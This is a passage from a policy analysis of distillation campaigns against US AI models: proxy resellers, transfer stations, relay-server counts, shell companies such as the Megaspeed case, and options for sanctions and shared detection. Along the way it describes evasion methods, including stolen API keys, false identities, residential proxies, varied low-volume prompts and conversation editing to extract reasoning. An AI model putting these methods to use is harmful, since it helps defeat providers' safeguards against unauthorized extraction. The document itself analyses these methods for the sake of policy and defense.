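The campaigns took place despite restrictions on who could buy access. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. The 2024 proposed rule used a stricter threshold of 25 percent.

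OpenAI also excludes China. Since April 2025, it has required organizations to get verified before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone submits a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. But the check identifies the ID's holder, who may be an employee, a reseller or somebody paid to lend their name. It doesn't establish who owns the organization.

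The campaigns evaded the regional bans. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The campaigns also evaded the ownership rule, which a provider can apply only if it knows which company it is dealing with. The proxy services hid this by opening accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. In those cases, a provider could have correctly verified the key's owner and still served someone else who was using the key.

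OpenAI's check is harder to assess. The agencies list GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 among the models that StepFun distilled in late 2025 and early 2026, after OpenAI had introduced verification. StepFun might have passed the check with borrowed documents, bought access through a verified third party, or used features that didn't require verification. No provider has published how many distillers its checks turned away, so the campaigns show that distillers can get around the checks but not how often they do.

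In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. The largest campaigns came after that. By September, Anthropic could also require proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale or use from China, and it banned those that failed the check. This practice resembles the 2024 proposal's exemption for providers that watch for red flags.

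Bans alone did little to stop determined users. In May, Anthropic cut off a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. Its operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready.

Anthropic has reported more success from protecting the reasoning itself. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, reports early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent reduction in the data that distillers harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to 许, one new safeguard prevents API accounts created after August 31, 2026, from editing the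 earlier part of a conversation with the newest models, which blocks a common way of extracting reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

These figures concern reasoning, so a distiller can still buy final answers or use Claude to grade its own model's work. It can also move to a developer with weaker protection, as Zhipu did when it wanted cybersecurity skills. Zhipu abandoned Claude Fable 5 because the safeguards were too strong and turned to another US company's leading model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Even one trillion would be worth $20 million at the price assumed earlier, so a provider has a financial reason not to look very hard for distillers.

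### How the operators came to light

The customers' behavior seems to have exposed the campaigns, and payment methods, IP addresses and metadata then showed who was behind them. The names customers gave when they signed up helped little, except perhaps where they turned out to be false.

Know-your-customer rules can still be useful, since the payment records and IP logs in the 2024 proposed rule are the kind of evidence that helped Anthropic. But both are getting easier to disguise. Alibaba's first pool paid with virtual cards and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The agencies say that Chinese companies now remove identifying metadata automatically.

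The known cases are those in which somebody made a mistake or sent so much traffic that Anthropic investigated. A laboratory that varied its prompts, kept its traffic low and left its staff's details out of its requests might not appear in any of these disclosures.

Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that identified the holder of such an account would have found a proxy service, and would have needed that service's records to learn that three competing laboratories were using the account.

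## Resellers and proxy services for model access

Many of the accounts in the distillation campaigns belonged to businesses that sell access to US models to anybody who pays. Most of their customers are probably ordinary people with no interest in distillation. These businesses are a problem for a generation declaration because the model company can count every token correctly and still not know who received the tokens.

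### What each link hides

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou wants a billion tokens of worked solutions from Claude. A direct sale would give Anthropic the name on the account, the payment details, the IP address and the full series of requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces how Anthropic loses this information as intermediaries come between the two companies.

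The first intermediary might be a cloud platform. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. Amazon has all the facts that Anthropic would have had about a direct customer, but Anthropic may have few or none of them.

An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives customers a single API for many companies' models. It can forward requests under its own credentials and from its own servers, so the model company sees the aggregator's name and location instead of the customer's. It may also divide one customer's requests among several model companies, so that each sees only some of them. The aggregator still knows which requests came from the same customer. Customers can also run similar routing software themselves, in which case no outside company has a record linking the requests.

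A reseller sells accounts that someone else opened, or API keys from those accounts. The name and payment details on file then don't identify the actual user, even if the model company has checked them. Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that recruiters respond by paying people in poorer countries to complete such checks in person.

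A transfer station, which passes many customers' requests through a pool of accounts, hides the most about its customers. The model company sees the location of the station's server rather than the customers' locations. The station also spreads each customer's requests across many accounts and mixes several customers' requests in each account. Customers pay the station in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so the model company never sees their payments.

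The table shows what a model company can usually learn from its own records about the person at the end of the chain.

| Seller the user deals with | Name | Location | Payment | Which requests belong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Yes, if the account details are true | Yes, unless the user hides it | Yes | Yes, for its own models |
| Cloud platform | Held by the platform | Held by the platform | Held by the platform | Held by the platform |
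| Aggregator | Held by the aggregator | Held by the aggregator | Held by the aggregator | Only a fragment |
| Reseller of accounts | Lost | Sometimes | Lost | Yes, within one account |
| Transfer station | Lost | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost |

In practice, a reseller may buy wholesale from a transfer station, and some stations don't use accounts at the model company. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that stations also get access through consumer products built on US models. In those cases, the model company's records list the product's maker, which may be an honest customer and a victim of the abuse.

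No intermediary can hide a prompt from whoever runs the model, because the model needs the prompt to answer it. The transfer station's operator can also read the prompt, but may not know who sent it, because many sellers in this market ask for no personal information, according to *free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells identity-checking software. The payment company presumably knows who the sender is, but its records are in China.

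### Evidence on the market

Resellers of access to Claude and ChatGPT advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare investigation published on November 23, describes about six tenants of one Beijing office building who spend their days selling such access. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* also describes the building, giving the figure as six of roughly 30 tenants and attributing it to one occupant. A single occupant's count is weak evidence of the market's size. CNAS gives a firmer figure of more than 50,000 transactions for the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms, though a transaction could be a few dollars' worth of tokens.

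In September 2026, news reports gave two counts of the servers behind this trade, about 10,800 and more than 80,000, both from a study by Team Cymru, a network security company. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the number later grew past 80,000. The detailed findings cover the first group, which was spread over 457 networks, with no hosting company responsible for more than about 11 percent. It isn't clear how much of the growth came from new relays rather than more scanning. If the larger figure is a running total, it may also include servers that have since closed.

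Neither figure is a count of businesses or customers, since one operator can run many servers. Cimpanu (2026) also notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that ordinary companies use the same kind of gateway to save on tokens. However, the researchers examined a sample of 100 servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services.

Team Cymru also measured traffic at one cluster of relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to 304 relays and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes.

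At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1.4 gigabytes is 350 million tokens, or 1.3 billion a month. This estimate is rough because the formatting around each answer would lower the true figure and compression would raise it. If declarations were required above a billion output tokens a month, as in the earlier illustration, the 17 relays together would just cross the threshold, while the average relay would reach about 8 percent of it.

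Cimpanu reports that some clusters looked like distillation, but according to Markovic the researchers could not confirm this because they could not see the prompts or answers. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads fits ordinary programming at least as well, because coding agents resend files and earlier conversation at every step. A laboratory collecting worked solutions would instead send short questions and receive long answers, although the ratio would also fit a laboratory that uses Claude as a grader.

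*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though its own figure implies that most of the services don't accept cryptocurrency. It also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after a US company releases a new model, but it acknowledges that the data can't confirm why. The rise could come from companies such as MiniMax, which moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, or from programmers eager to try new models.

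Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined the published code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used a "shadow API", the paper's term for an unofficial service that gets around regional bans. The researchers traced the addresses of these services to other code and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17, only one had a valid corporate registration, and four had closed by the time of writing.

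### Prices and quality

According to Qian, transfer stations usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens that would officially cost $1. Lenhard, whose company Vectoral published the research, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, and median discounts of 94 to 98 percent at the ten cheapest of 49 relays. (Lenhard gives the package price as 13 cents per dollar, but seems to have divided yuan by dollars without converting. The correct figure is about 2 cents.)

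The next table applies these prices to the earlier example of a billion tokens at an official price of $20,000, assuming 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Seller | Price per $1 of official usage | Cost of a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | $1.00 | $20,000 |
| Typical transfer station (Qian) | 14 cents | $2,900 |
| Ten cheapest relays (Lenhard) | 2 to 6 cents | $440 to $1,180 |
| Cheapest package (Lenhard) | 2 cents | $360 |

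At these prices, customers would have a reason to use transfer stations even if US companies lifted their regional bans.

The discount comes partly from promotional credit, shared subscriptions and stolen payment cards, and partly from cheating the customer. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (individual models as sold by a service), and 11 failed a test of whether they were the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent on a medical exam through the official API and about 37 percent through the unofficial APIs. The tests covered only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, although Qian describes the study as an audit of 17.

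A laboratory that pays a reseller for Claude's answers wastes its money if the reseller substitutes a weaker model. Large buyers can probably protect themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese AI companies evaluate the answers to detect tampering by US providers, and the same checks should expose many substitutions.

Some operators may also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers describe these sales as the real source of profit and cheap access as mainly a way to attract customers. Whether operators do this systematically is unverified, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate online. If the practice is common, it would undermine declarations even with better identity checks, because a laboratory could buy a billion tokens of other people's conversations, as SenseTime did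 on some scale, without being the customer for whom the model generated them.

### Ordinary customers as cover

Qian argues that most of the proxy market exists to serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want better models than they can legally buy, and that the White House and Anthropic misread it by describing proxy networks mainly as tools of Chinese laboratories. A laboratory that needs to hide its activity can use this existing market.

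In a hypothetical example, 2,000 programmers each send 50 requests a day through one transfer station, for a daily total of 100,000. A laboratory that adds 5,000 a day increases the total by 5 percent. Its requests go through the same accounts as the programmers' requests, and many also concern software. CNAS concludes that model companies can't reliably distinguish the resulting pattern from normal use.

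Counting usage by customer instead of by account would only partly solve the problem of proxy services. If the model company links all of a proxy service's accounts and counts them together, it reports a single very large customer, even though many programmers and a laboratory are using the service. The report would give investigators a place to start, but only the service's operator could separate the laboratory's usage from the programmers'.

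The user's location is also unreliable. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, according to Qian, who suspects that Chinese users are part of the reason. CNAS scanned the internet for software that many stations run and found a disproportionate number of installations in Singapore and Hong Kong. But Singapore is a rich city with many technology companies, so an address there is weak evidence about any one customer.

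### Who could be made to report

A lawful aggregator could file reports. It is a registered company with a public address, it discloses which model companies it sends requests to, and it would lose its business if those companies cut it off. CNAS says that aggregators hold the data linking customers to their requests but have no obligation to share it. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer has to turn it on.

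Qian describes aggregators as working under transparent enterprise agreements with model companies, while CNAS says they have no formal relationships with those companies. Model companies could add a reporting duty to any existing agreements without waiting for Congress, but if CNAS is right, they would first have to negotiate such terms or threaten to withdraw access.

An illicit transfer station would not report truthfully, because its customers pay it to hide them. According to CNAS, one large station lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses. Even an honest operator might not have its customers' names.

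Many businesses fall between these cases. A software company that resells Claude inside its own product is an intermediary, and so is a properly registered foreign aggregator that barely checks its customers. Regulators writing a reporting duty would have to decide how much reselling makes a company responsible for identifying its users. The same question arose for rented servers under the 2024 proposed rule.

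### Sanctions

CNAS recommends that BIS add transfer stations, and foreign aggregators that carry distillation traffic, to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled US goods and technology. It concedes that listing a station might not stop US companies from answering its requests, because BIS does not currently treat API access as a controlled item. But the government's position may be less settled than this suggests. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk about a private Commerce Department letter to Anthropic that restricted foreign access to a model, possibly including API access.

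CNAS wants the president to declare a new emergency under IEEPA and use it to bar US companies from serving designated foreigners. The government would impose financial sanctions on the intermediaries first. Chinese developers would initially lose only their access to US computing and model services, but the government could freeze their assets if distillation continued.

Sanctions require a named target, but 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found had no transparent operator. A listed station can also reopen under a new name. CNAS suggests that model companies check newcomers more closely if they share servers, staff or payment channels with a listed station. This might work against a station's larger suppliers, which have more to lose by starting again, but it seems less useful against an individual with a rented server.

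An article in Lawfare raises a different objection, to sanctions on the developers. It argues that because Chinese AI companies must pass a state registration process before they can operate, they are participants in a state-directed system and not independent rule-breakers whom sanctions might deter. This is a good reason to doubt that sanctions would change the companies' minds, but a weaker reason to think sanctions would have no effect, since losing foreign suppliers and customers would hurt a company whatever its motives.

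### Prosecution

Selling access against a model company's terms is not necessarily a crime. The general bans on using Claude and ChatGPT in China are the companies' own, although Chainalysis attributes them to the US government. But CNAS thinks that using stolen cards or false credentials may amount to wire fraud and unauthorized computer access, and that handling the proceeds could be money laundering. Feldman also argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers.

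In December 2024, Microsoft set a partial precedent by bringing a civil suit against the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud. Customers had used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. US prosecutors would need help from governments like these, and some would refuse. China could close transfer stations under its own rule that AI services must register, but Qian finds the government not especially motivated to cut off developers' access to US models.

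The US government's position may make it harder to get other governments to cooperate. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects that Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. This objection doesn't excuse the use of stolen payment cards, and a prosecutor could avoid it by charging only the fraud. It is more awkward for a diplomat who asks Singapore to close a proxy service because of how a customer used the model's outputs.

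CNAS also wants FinCEN to warn banks about transfer stations. A warning could expose the purchase of accounts and foreign payment cards, but it would probably reveal little about the stations' customers, since a student in Wuhan can pay a seller in Beijing in yuan without the payment going through an American bank.

### Duties on lawful intermediaries

A law could require cloud platforms and aggregators to identify and report heavy users, much as the 2024 proposed rule would have made cloud providers supervise their foreign resellers. CNAS wants US companies only to share warning signs voluntarily, and would reserve the Entity List for foreign aggregators that lack adequate know-your-customer checks and that investigators have identified as conduits for distillation.

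Mandatory reports would close a gap, because an aggregator could report a customer's total usage even when it had divided the requests among several model companies. But the duty would conflict with the privacy that cloud platforms promise their customers. It would also burden businesses that already identify themselves, while customers who wanted to avoid being reported could move to a transfer station or run their own routing software, which anyone can download and which CNAS considers impossible to regulate. The reports would mainly help reveal campaigns that use lawful channels for their speed and reliability, and no one has published what share of campaigns do so.

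### Shared detection

Since the prompts reach whoever runs the model, CNAS proposes that US AI companies compare suspicious ones by sharing *hashes*, short codes computed from the text. The proposal follows the example of an industry forum in which internet platforms share hashes of terrorist content. Matching hashes at two companies would suggest a common campaign, without either company showing the other its customers' text.

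This approach works better than identity checks for transfer stations because it doesn't depend on who owns the account. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the customer changes one word, and Anthropic found distillers sending many variations of the same prompt. Looser matching would catch more distillers, but also more ordinary customers, who tend to ask similar things.

The legal objections to sharing information are mostly about uncertainty. Companies worry that antitrust law might treat it as collusion between competitors, and that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages and records, might forbid it. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance saying that properly limited sharing is allowed. Guidance can clarify existing exceptions but can't create new ones, so a cautious company might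 still decline to share. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious host, but it did not include xAI when CNAS published its paper in June, and a distiller could switch to a company outside the forum.

Outsiders can also contribute. According to Markovic, Team Cymru gave the relay addresses it found to the affected AI companies. Such a list loses value quickly because operators replace blocked servers, often at hosting companies that also serve legitimate businesses. It may be more useful for linking accounts than for blocking them, since a model company could use it to find, for example, 300 accounts behind one relay, a connection the sign-up forms would not show.

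## Shell companies and ownership tests

A buyer who doesn't want to depend on other people's accounts can register a company and open accounts in its name. MiniMax used a shell company to enter the proxy business. A shell company exists legally and can pay its bills, so it passes the simplest identity checks. The seller also needs to know who owns the company and who gives it instructions, and company registers are often a poor source for either.

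### Four tests of ownership

US regulators and AI companies use different tests to decide when a customer is too closely tied to a foreign country or a restricted company.

| Test | What brings a customer under it | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owners (2024 proposed rule) | The customer is foreign, or a foreign individual has substantial control or at least 25 percent ownership | The cloud provider must identify the customer and its owners | Proposed, not law |
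| Headquarters and ultimate parent (EAR) | The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to the customer, or to data centers that rent it large amounts of computing power | Law |
| Affiliates Rule (EAR) | Companies on the Entity List together own at least 50 percent | Sellers need the licenses they would need for the listed owners | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
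| Majority ownership (Anthropic) | Companies from unsupported regions own more than 50 percent | Anthropic refuses to sell access | Company policy since September 2025 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the Affiliates Rule to close a gap in the Entity List. As DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains, the restrictions on a listed company had covered its branches but not "legally distinct" subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Indirect shares count, and BIS adds together the shares of different listed owners, so two with 25 percent each are enough. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025), the strictest license requirements apply when a seller can't work out the exact percentages.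 This default is useful because it gives a customer with an unclear ownership chain a reason to explain it.

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for less than six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November 2025. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the suspension to a trade deal between the United States and China. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months without giving a reason. The rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

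### One customer under all four

Suppose a fictional Singapore company called Straits Data wants to buy chips, rent servers from a US cloud provider and use Claude. Its ownership structure is not unusual. A Hong Kong company owns 49 percent of it, and a British Virgin Islands company owns the other 51 percent. A Beijing AI laboratory on the Entity List owns all of the Hong Kong company, and the laboratory's founder owns 60 percent of the laboratory. The Virgin Islands company's papers list its owner as Ms. Lee, a Singaporean accountant, but she has privately agreed to hold her shares for the laboratory and vote as it tells her.

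The 25 percent test works best when the provider has only the ownership documents. Multiplying the founder's 60 percent stake in the laboratory by the laboratory's 49 percent stake in Straits Data gives 29.4 percent, so the cloud provider would have to identify the founder as well as Lee. If the laboratory instead belonged to dozens of investors with small stakes, none of them would reach 25 percent, and the provider would have to judge who had substantial control. Even when the test identifies the owners, the 2024 proposal would not require the provider to turn Straits Data away.

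On paper, the headquarters test doesn't catch Straits Data, because the company has its headquarters in Singapore and its majority shareholder traces back to Lee. The due diligence required by BIS's November rule should flag the 49 percent Hong Kong stake, since Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A careful seller would then ask more about Lee. But a Chinese minority stake by itself doesn't seem to require a license.

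The listed owners hold 49 percent, one percentage point too little for the Affiliates Rule to apply, if it were in force. Anthropic's rule would not apply either. If Lee's company sold 1 percent to another listed Chinese company, the listed owners would hold exactly 50 percent, which would meet the Affiliates Rule's threshold but not Anthropic's.

All four tests work once someone finds the private agreement showing that the laboratory owns everything. Nearly all of them fail again if the laboratory sells its shares and becomes an ordinary customer of Straits Data.

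| Test | Papers as filed | Private agreement found | Laboratory owns nothing and is only a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent or substantial control | Finds the founder and Lee | Finds the founder behind Lee | Probably finds only Lee |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent | Misses | Catches | Misses the ownership link, but BIS's November rule could cover chips rented on to the laboratory |
| Affiliates Rule | Misses by one point | Catches | Misses |
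| Anthropic's majority rule | Misses | Catches | Misses |

The customer arrangement would suit a distiller. Straits Data could buy a billion tokens of worked solutions under its own name and send the files to the laboratory. The seller could identify every shareholder in Straits Data and still not know where the text went.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. Whether those purchases were legal depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. A buyer with a Chinese parent already needed a license for the chips, although renting them to Chinese customers was still lawful.

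Liang traces the company to 7Road International, incorporated in Singapore in September 2015. In March 2023, it took the name Megaspeed and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Singapore's company register lists one director for both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong. A seller that checked no further than the register would see a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent.

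Reporters who visited the companies' addresses found little sign of them. For *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) looked for another of Tan's companies, Monster Investment, and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. In November 2026, the Straits Times found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), summarizing press reports in a letter to the commerce secretary, described near-empty offices, executives mostly based in China, and a chief executive, Tan, living in Shanghai. An empty office is not an offense, and many small companies borrow an address, but few of them buy billions of dollars of hardware. The executives' location could matter more, because BIS might argue that a company run from Shanghai has its headquarters there.

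Accounts of the older Chinese connection differ. Cotton called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, calls it a gaming company with state-backed investors. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, reports that corporate records link Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". The two more cautious descriptions are consistent with each other and probably closer to the truth. All four tests are based on present ownership, so a past investor justifies closer scrutiny but doesn't bring the company under any of them.

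The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) shows that a list of directors can omit someone who controls the company. According to Liang, Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but the ministry describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its "key controllers" at the time of an investigation that began in February 2025. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They also found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offense over the declarations they were investigating, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The substantial-control half of the 25 percent test is meant to cover people in this position, but a seller can apply it only if someone truthfully discloses who has control.

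#### Money and customers

Megaspeed's finances give better leads than its share register. Thairath Online, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from. Some of it may have come from Alibaba. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. If Alibaba paid for the chips and then used them, it would have had considerable influence without owning any shares, much like the laboratory in the table's last column. The arrangement alone doesn't show that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed or that any chips left Malaysia.

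US officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap is suspicious but may be partly innocent, since Cotton's letter says US officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. The same letter says the chips traveled through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. World Trade Scanner identifies the subsidiary as Inspur's US arm and reports that it handled most of the purchases. There was therefore often at least one intermediary between Nvidia and the company it needed to check.

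#### The answers, and what remains unproved

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In November 2026, it said a US law firm would count its chips and review its compliance. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the next month. The listing shows that Nvidia thought the risk too high after the government's request, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had found diverted chips or a hidden owner.

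The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed are known. On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS doesn't state in the rule that a diversion took place. No one has publicly established that Megaspeed has a Chinese ultimate parent.

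With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name the companies individually, and a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not automatically be restricted. If the rule returns, it will cover companies that Megaspeed owns. It does not extend to a listed company's owners, so even under the rule, listing Megaspeed alone would not have restricted its parent, Swiftdata.

Singapore's police tried to find out whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else. They had powers that no seller has, including the power to take Huang's passport, but they struggled to get information from abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs had said of the wider server investigations in March 2025 that "we have no visibility beyond our borders". By its account, the US server supplier Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, and repeated requests to US authorities for help with the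 company produced little. Six other people under investigation have stayed out of Singapore since the inquiry began. An AI company opening an account in an afternoon has little chance of settling such a question when two governments have not done so in nearly two years.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Megaspeed is a single, unusually large case. Broader evidence comes from finance, where international standards have long required the agents who form companies to identify the real owners. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*, whether those standards work depends mainly on these agents. The researchers tested the agents by posing as customers who wanted an untraceable company.

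Researchers posing as 21 fictitious people sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 shell-company agents in 182 countries (Sharman, *Global Shell Games*, Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014). Some of the fictitious people looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. An agent complied by asking for proper proof of identity. *Global Shell Games* reports that 48 percent of replies contained no such request, and that 22 percent contained no request for any identity documents. If replies are independent, somebody who collects ten has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of finding at least one agent who asks for no documents.

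These shares count only the agents who replied, and some of those who didn't may have been refusing. The researchers collected offers, not finished companies, so an agent might have asked for a passport later. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the first round to 2011 and 2012, so the rates may well have changed since.

The pattern of who complied may be more useful to sellers today than the averages. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that agents were less likely to comply when offered a premium, and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Customers who looked corrupt got fewer replies, and the agents who did reply to them complied less. AI companies face a similar temptation, since a distiller can bring in a lot of revenue.

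*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that agents in rich OECD countries complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. The Virgin Islands company in the Straits Data example might therefore be better documented than a Delaware company. A tax-haven address would be a poor choice for a provider's main warning sign.

The United States has since moved further from recording who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, using the same test of substantial control or 25 percent ownership as the 2024 proposed rule. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so a Delaware company with a single owner in Shanghai has nothing to report. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a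 US state must still report, but they no longer have to name American owners. Cloud and AI companies could not have searched the database anyway, because the law reserved it mainly for government agencies and for banks with their customers' consent. The exemption mostly hurts investigators, who lose a second statement of ownership to compare with what the customer told the seller.

### What a shell costs its user

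The checks still have some value, because shell companies take time and money to set up, and a buyer who wants to stay below a threshold needs more of them the faster it buys. Suppose a distiller wants 100 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at the price assumed earlier, and each shell costs $2,000 a year to set up and maintain. If a declaration applied above a billion tokens a month per customer, the distiller would need just over 100 shells to finish within a month, at a cost of about $200,000, but only nine to finish within a year, at a cost of $18,000.

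The cost is therefore small, at most a tenth of the bill under these made-up figures. The delay could hurt a distiller more, since MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model suggests that it cared a lot about getting answers from the latest model. A distiller could prepare its shells in advance, but a hundred of them would need directors, addresses and payment methods. They would probably share some of these, and an investigator who found one shell could use the overlap to find others.

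The questions a seller asks can also matter later, even if the customer lies. In a separate Singapore case, the Singapore Police Force (2026) established who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life and brought fraud charges against both the controller and the company. The charges in the case allege that buyers made false representations to their server suppliers. Five people and six companies have been charged (Singapore Police Force, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). Some of the offenses carry up to 20 years in prison. U.S. prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Evertiq.

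A signed statement that no Chinese company owns the customer could help prosecutors in the same way. They would only have to show that the customer lied to get access, not that distillation is illegal. The risk of prosecution gives a nervous accountant like Lee a good reason to refuse the job or charge more for it, but it is much less of a deterrent to an executive in Beijing, whom US courts are unlikely to reach.

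Prosecution also comes late. Singapore announced its first charges in February 2025 and was still adding defendants 21 months later. Investigators might still find and seize a server after such a delay, but a laboratory that has trained a model on bought answers already has what it paid for. Ownership checks deter only buyers who need a company. If providers examined companies closely but let individuals sign up with a card and an email address, most distillers would presumably go back to buying personal accounts from a transfer station, which is cheaper than forming a company and leaves fewer records.

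## Whether existing legal powers reach bulk generation

No US agency is known to have required a model provider to report how much text it generates for each customer. An agency that wanted such reports would have to use a law written for another purpose. The closest fit is the 2024 proposed rule, whose duties apply only to companies that sell an "IaaS product".

### Is a hosted model an IaaS product?

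Under the definition, as reproduced by AGORA, the product must provide processing, storage, networks or other "fundamental computing resources", and the customer must be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A customer who sends mathematics problems to Claude uses a lot of processing but can't install anything, and uses the same model that Anthropic chose for every other customer. Under the definition, the customer also typically controls the operating system, storage and applications, but an API customer controls none of these.

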